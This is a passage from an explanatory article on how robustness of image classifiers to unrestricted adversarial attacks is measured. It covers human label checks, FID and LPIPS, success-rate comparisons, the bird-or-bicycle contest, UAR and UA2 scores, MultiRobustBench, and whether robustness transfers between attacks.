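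The wording of the task can also affect how often raters choose the right label. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a 2019 paper that Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded in 2023, includes in its later version a study in which four raters chose a label for each image from a list. The majority was right for 95.4% of unaltered photographs and 91.2% of attacked ones. Accuracy was lowest, at 80.2%, for Glitch, an attack that shifts the colours in horizontal bars. But raters were told that one of the listed labels was present and asked not to answer "corrupted" unless necessary, so a rater who can't tell what an image shows may pick the most likely label and be right.

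An auxiliary classifier can label millions of images, but it gets some of them wrong. If the attack's loss includes that classifier's confidence, as in the GAN search by Song and colleagues, the attack favours images that the classifier labels confidently, whether or not the labels are right. Rando and colleagues describe the same problem with language models that judge whether another model's output is harmful. An attack that also fools the judge looks weak, and a defence that uses the same judge internally looks perfect. With images, an evaluator who counts an error only when the target and auxiliary classifiers disagree would find no errors if the two were the same network, and could miss many if they were similar.

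FID doesn't check labels at all, because its formula uses only the features of two whole sets of images:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images. A generator that drew perfect 8s when given the label 3, and perfect 3s when given the label 8, could have an excellent FID even though all those labels were wrong. A few unreadable images in a large set would also barely change the FID.

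LPIPS can only be computed against an original image, and a low distance doesn't guarantee that the label is the same, since closing the two gaps in a 3 turns it into an 8 with very little ink. A high distance doesn't mean that the label has changed either. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after the photograph is turned on its side. An attacker can also optimise an image for a low LPIPS, as IDATA does. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) runs two attacks that search for errors within an LPIPS budget. LPIPS is useful as a limit in such attacks, but it can't replace a check of the label.

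### Why success rates don't compare

In a made-up example, a classifier labels all 1,000 of its test images correctly. A restricted attack alters those images, and a generative attack makes 1,000 new ones.

| | Restricted attack | Generative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images tried | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Images the classifier gets wrong | 400 | 200 |
| Wrong answers on images people recognise | 392 | 170 |
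| Wrong answers ÷ images tried | 40% | 20% |
| Recognisable errors ÷ images tried | 39% | 17% |
| Recognisable errors ÷ wrong answers | 98% | 85% |

A paper on the restricted attack would normally report 40%, while one that followed Song and colleagues' method would report 85% for the generative attack. The generative attack would then look twice as strong, although it found fewer than half as many recognisable errors as the restricted attack. Dunn and colleagues' 80% was calculated on the same basis as the 85% here.

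Dividing by the number of images tried makes the figures more alike, but a generative attacker can keep drawing new images. If each image has a 17% chance of producing a recognisable error, ten independent draws will include at least one such error 84% of the time. A success rate for this kind of attack is therefore hard to interpret without the number of draws allowed.

Attacks that alter existing images have smaller versions of this problem. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measure the success rate only on images that the model classified correctly before the attack. For some collections they had only the altered images, so they estimated the rate from the difference in accuracy between these and a similar set of ordinary images. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify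 20 of those but corrects four others. Accuracy falls from 80% to 64%, a relative drop of 20%, but the true success rate is 20/80, or 25%. When the team compared the estimate with the true rate in 684 cases, the estimate was 3.09 points too low on average.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues designed their contest so that it needed no success rate. A defence had to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain, and a single confident error would defeat it.

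Attackers would get the defence's code and weights and could submit any picture, including their own photographs, 3D renderings and the output of generative models. A submission would win if every human judge agreed that it plainly showed a bird and the model classified it as a bicycle, or the reverse. The model could abstain on any number of attack images, but the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images to prevent a defence from abstaining on everything.

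Half of the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days, and the other half was for attackers. The organisers planned to publish all submitted attack images at the end of each week. A new defence would have to withstand every image already submitted, so nobody could win by fixing one fault and reintroducing an old one.

The rule gives a clear result, but it can't show which of two broken defences is better. It also relies on judges agreeing on what is obvious. Brown and Olsson gave a bird riding a bicycle as an example of an ambiguous picture, but many cases are less clear. In the project's list of questions, copied at Ecosyste.ms, a user called davidwagner asked what "occluded" meant and which of the supplied images were unambiguous.

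Before the contest proper, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. The table gives accuracy on the bird-or-bicycle task, with each model allowed to abstain on 20% of the images:

| Model | Rotations and shifts | $l_\infty$ attack | $l_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet network | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Entry by Qin and Uesato (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

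The perfect score shows that a network can withstand three attacks announced in advance. Brown and colleagues wanted a contest in which attackers could choose any attack because they had expected some defences to do well on these three and fail on others.

That contest seems never to have started. In April 2020, according to another copy at Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were checking the winning entry and "preparing to launch the full-fledged version of the contest". As of December 2025, the listing *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples* dated the last change to the code to September 2020. Around 2021 a user asked whether the organisers had abandoned the project, and a question from around 2022 about its status was still open about two years later. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate competition that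 used ImageNet instead of two classes.

### Budgets for snow, fog and warping

Another way to widen the test is to keep a budget but apply it to something other than pixel values. The original 2019 version of the unforeseen-adversaries paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, introduced four such attacks. Snow adjusts the brightness and direction of snowflakes, Fog adjusts a bank of fog, Gabor covers the image with striped noise, and JPEG alters the image in its compressed form. The paper also adapted Elastic, which warps the image, from earlier work.

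In the later version, Kaufmann and colleagues write the attacked image as $A(x, \delta)$, where $\delta$ is a list of settings whose size is limited by $\lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \epsilon$. In an ordinary attack, $A$ adds $\delta$ to the pixels, while in Elastic, $\delta$ determines how far each pixel moves. PGD searches for harmful settings in both cases.

The budgets then have different units. The 2023 version uses a medium budget of 15 for Snow and 0.25 for Elastic on ImageNet, and nobody could tell from these numbers which attack is harsher. Kang and colleagues therefore calibrated each attack by its effect on networks trained against that same attack:

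- The smallest budget is the largest one that costs such a network almost no accuracy, at most three points out of 87%.
- The largest budget is the smallest one that brings the network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
- Between these limits, the team picked six budgets at which the trained networks' accuracies were close to those for the $l_\infty$ attack.

A model's score for one attack, its UAR, adds up its accuracy at the six budgets and divides by the best accuracy that training against the attack achieved:

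$$\mathrm{UAR} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Best}(\epsilon_k)}$$

Suppose there are only three budgets, and a model scores 60%, 30% and 10% where the best trained networks score 80%, 70% and 50%. The model's scores total 100 and the best networks' total 200, so its UAR is 50. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), warns that testing too narrow a range of budgets can reverse the conclusions. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, a network trained against $l_2$ changes seemed to resist Elastic at small budgets but failed at large ones.

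Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their attacks did little harm, and that faint snowflakes in the right places fooled a network more easily than heavy random snow. The 2023 figures are mostly consistent with this. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 75.2% of a sample of ordinary images, 74.8% with random snow and 0.1% with optimised snow. Averaged over eight attacks, its accuracy was about 56% with random settings and 1.6% with optimised ones. Kaleidoscope, which lays coloured polygons over the picture, is an exception. Its random version alone reduced accuracy to 6.3%, so most of its damage comes from the polygons themselves rather than from optimising them.

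### MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. The attacks cover the $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ norms, colour changes, two ways of moving pixels, two JPEG attacks and the pair of LPIPS attacks, which count as one. To save time, they used only two parts of AutoAttack, APGD-T and FAB-T, for the norms.

The ratio for each attack is the model's accuracy under that attack divided by the accuracy of a small network trained against it, multiplied by 100. If the model has 40% accuracy under one attack and the trained network has 50%, the ratio is 80. If the model has 2% under a second attack and the network trained against that attack has 40%, the ratio is 5. Across these two attacks, the model's average ratio is 42.5 and its worst is 5.

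Over all 180 combinations of attack and strength, the best average was 67.76 and the best worst case was 3.30. Even the top model in the worst-case ranking therefore had an accuracy of at most 3.3% under some attack, less than the 10% expected from guessing. A program that answered "cat" for every image would do better, because it would be right on 10% of the test images under any attack, so its lowest ratio could not fall below 10. The worst-case ranking is a poor way to choose among these models, and its top three were also the three least accurate on unaltered images.

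The average ranking is more informative. The top model was trained against three norms together, but a model trained only against $l_2$ changes, with a million extra synthetic images, came second with 65.44. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist, and no model had an average ratio above 38.48 for Elastic. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, solely because of Elastic.

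### Does robustness to small changes carry over?

Training against small changes does help against many other attacks. Kang and colleagues measured this on 100 ImageNet classes. The right-hand column averages the UAR over $l_1$, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor, none of which the networks had met in training:

| Training | Unaltered images | UAR, $l_\infty$ | Average UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
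| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $l_\infty$, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $l_\infty$, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $l_2$, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

The heaviest $l_\infty$ training more than doubled the average score against the six other attacks, but milder training raised it further. The most heavily trained network had a much higher $l_\infty$ score, so an evaluator who looked only at $l_\infty$ would have preferred it, even though it was less robust to the other attacks. One of the six, $l_1$, is also norm-limited, so the averages probably overstate how far robustness carries over to snow and warping.

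The 2023 version has a harder test with eight attacks, all outside the usual norms. Its score, UA2, is the average accuracy at the medium budget. A ResNet-50 scored 1.6% with standard training, 10.0% with $l_\infty$ training and 13.9% with $l_2$ training, all far below the roughly 90% that people scored.

Other networks did better without any adversarial training. A large ConvNeXt-V2, a modern convolutional network, scored 19.2% on UA2 and 0.0% under $l_\infty$ changes of 4/255. An older ConvNeXt design trained against such changes scored 22.3% on UA2 and 58.0% under the $l_\infty$ changes. The adversarially trained network did much better against JPEG (39.0% against 0.0%) and Snow (30.2% against 4.0%), but worse against Gabor (12.8% against 23.1%) and Kaleidoscope (2.5% against 16.1%). The networks also differ in size and training data, so adversarial training may not explain all of these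 differences. The results still show that a network can have some robustness to other attacks without being robust to small pixel changes.

DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabelled photographs, had the highest UA2 score, 27.7%, but this may overestimate its robustness because all eight UA2 attacks search with PGD. Under $l_\infty$ PGD, DINOv2's accuracy was 16.7% at a budget of 2/255 and still 14.4% at 8/255. Such a small drop suggests that the attack was failing. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack instead, accuracy fell to 0.0% at every budget. The same change of attack lowered an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy by only three to six points.

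The contest's warm-up is a clearer example of robustness failing to transfer between attacks. Google's baseline, a network trained with PGD to distinguish two kinds of MNIST digit, had 0% accuracy under rotations and shifts. The standard ImageNet network in the bird-or-bicycle table had the opposite pattern, with 92.2% accuracy under rotations and shifts but almost none under pixel changes. The generative attacks in the last two sections also succeeded against many adversarially trained networks.

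Robustness may not transfer even between versions of the same attack. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks became robust to new shapes but not to new colours. Six people each labelled 25 images per difficulty level, and they were right more than 93% of the time at every level.

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested 36 models with six families of alterations that had no size limit. Attack success rates fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in model size and by about three for each tenfold increase in training data. The largest DINOv2 was the most robust, with an average attack success rate of 10.3%. This is compatible with DINOv2's collapse under APGD, because none of the alterations uses the model's gradients. Dai and colleagues found instead that, among networks trained against LPIPS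 attacks on CIFAR-10, small ones were more robust than large ones across the attacks they used. They suggest that large networks are more likely to overfit to the attack used in training.

In April 2026, Talluri still found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness on leading models, and ranked worst-case robustness to many attacks as the most important open problem in the evaluation literature. Training on a wider mix can raise the average. On the CIFAR-10 version of UA2, a method that learns what noise to train on scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for ordinary $l_\infty$ training.

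### No counterpart to AutoAttack

No suite of unrestricted attacks is as widely accepted as AutoAttack is for restricted ones. The closest candidates are MultiRobustBench and the eight attacks used to compute UA2, which have fixed settings and public code. Both cover a wider range of attacks than AutoAttack, but those attacks still start from an existing image and stay within a budget, so they are restricted too. Kaufmann and colleagues deliberately left attacks that use generative models out of the UA2 set, because such attacks are often hard to bound and can be unstable. MultiRobustBench covers only CIFAR-10, because running its 180 tests per model on larger images would take too much computation.

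Demand has also been limited. Rando and colleagues observe that the vast majority of research stayed with norm-limited changes, even after the 2018 papers on unrestricted attacks. Talluri notes that researchers also disagree about whether any fixed suite of attacks can be reliable, because a new kind of attack can change how the models rank.

An attack suite built on a generator would have to use a fixed generator, number of draws and voting rule, and its results would still depend on which images that generator can make. People would also have to label a new set of images for each new classifier, because each would fail on different images, whereas AutoAttack reuses the test set's labels.
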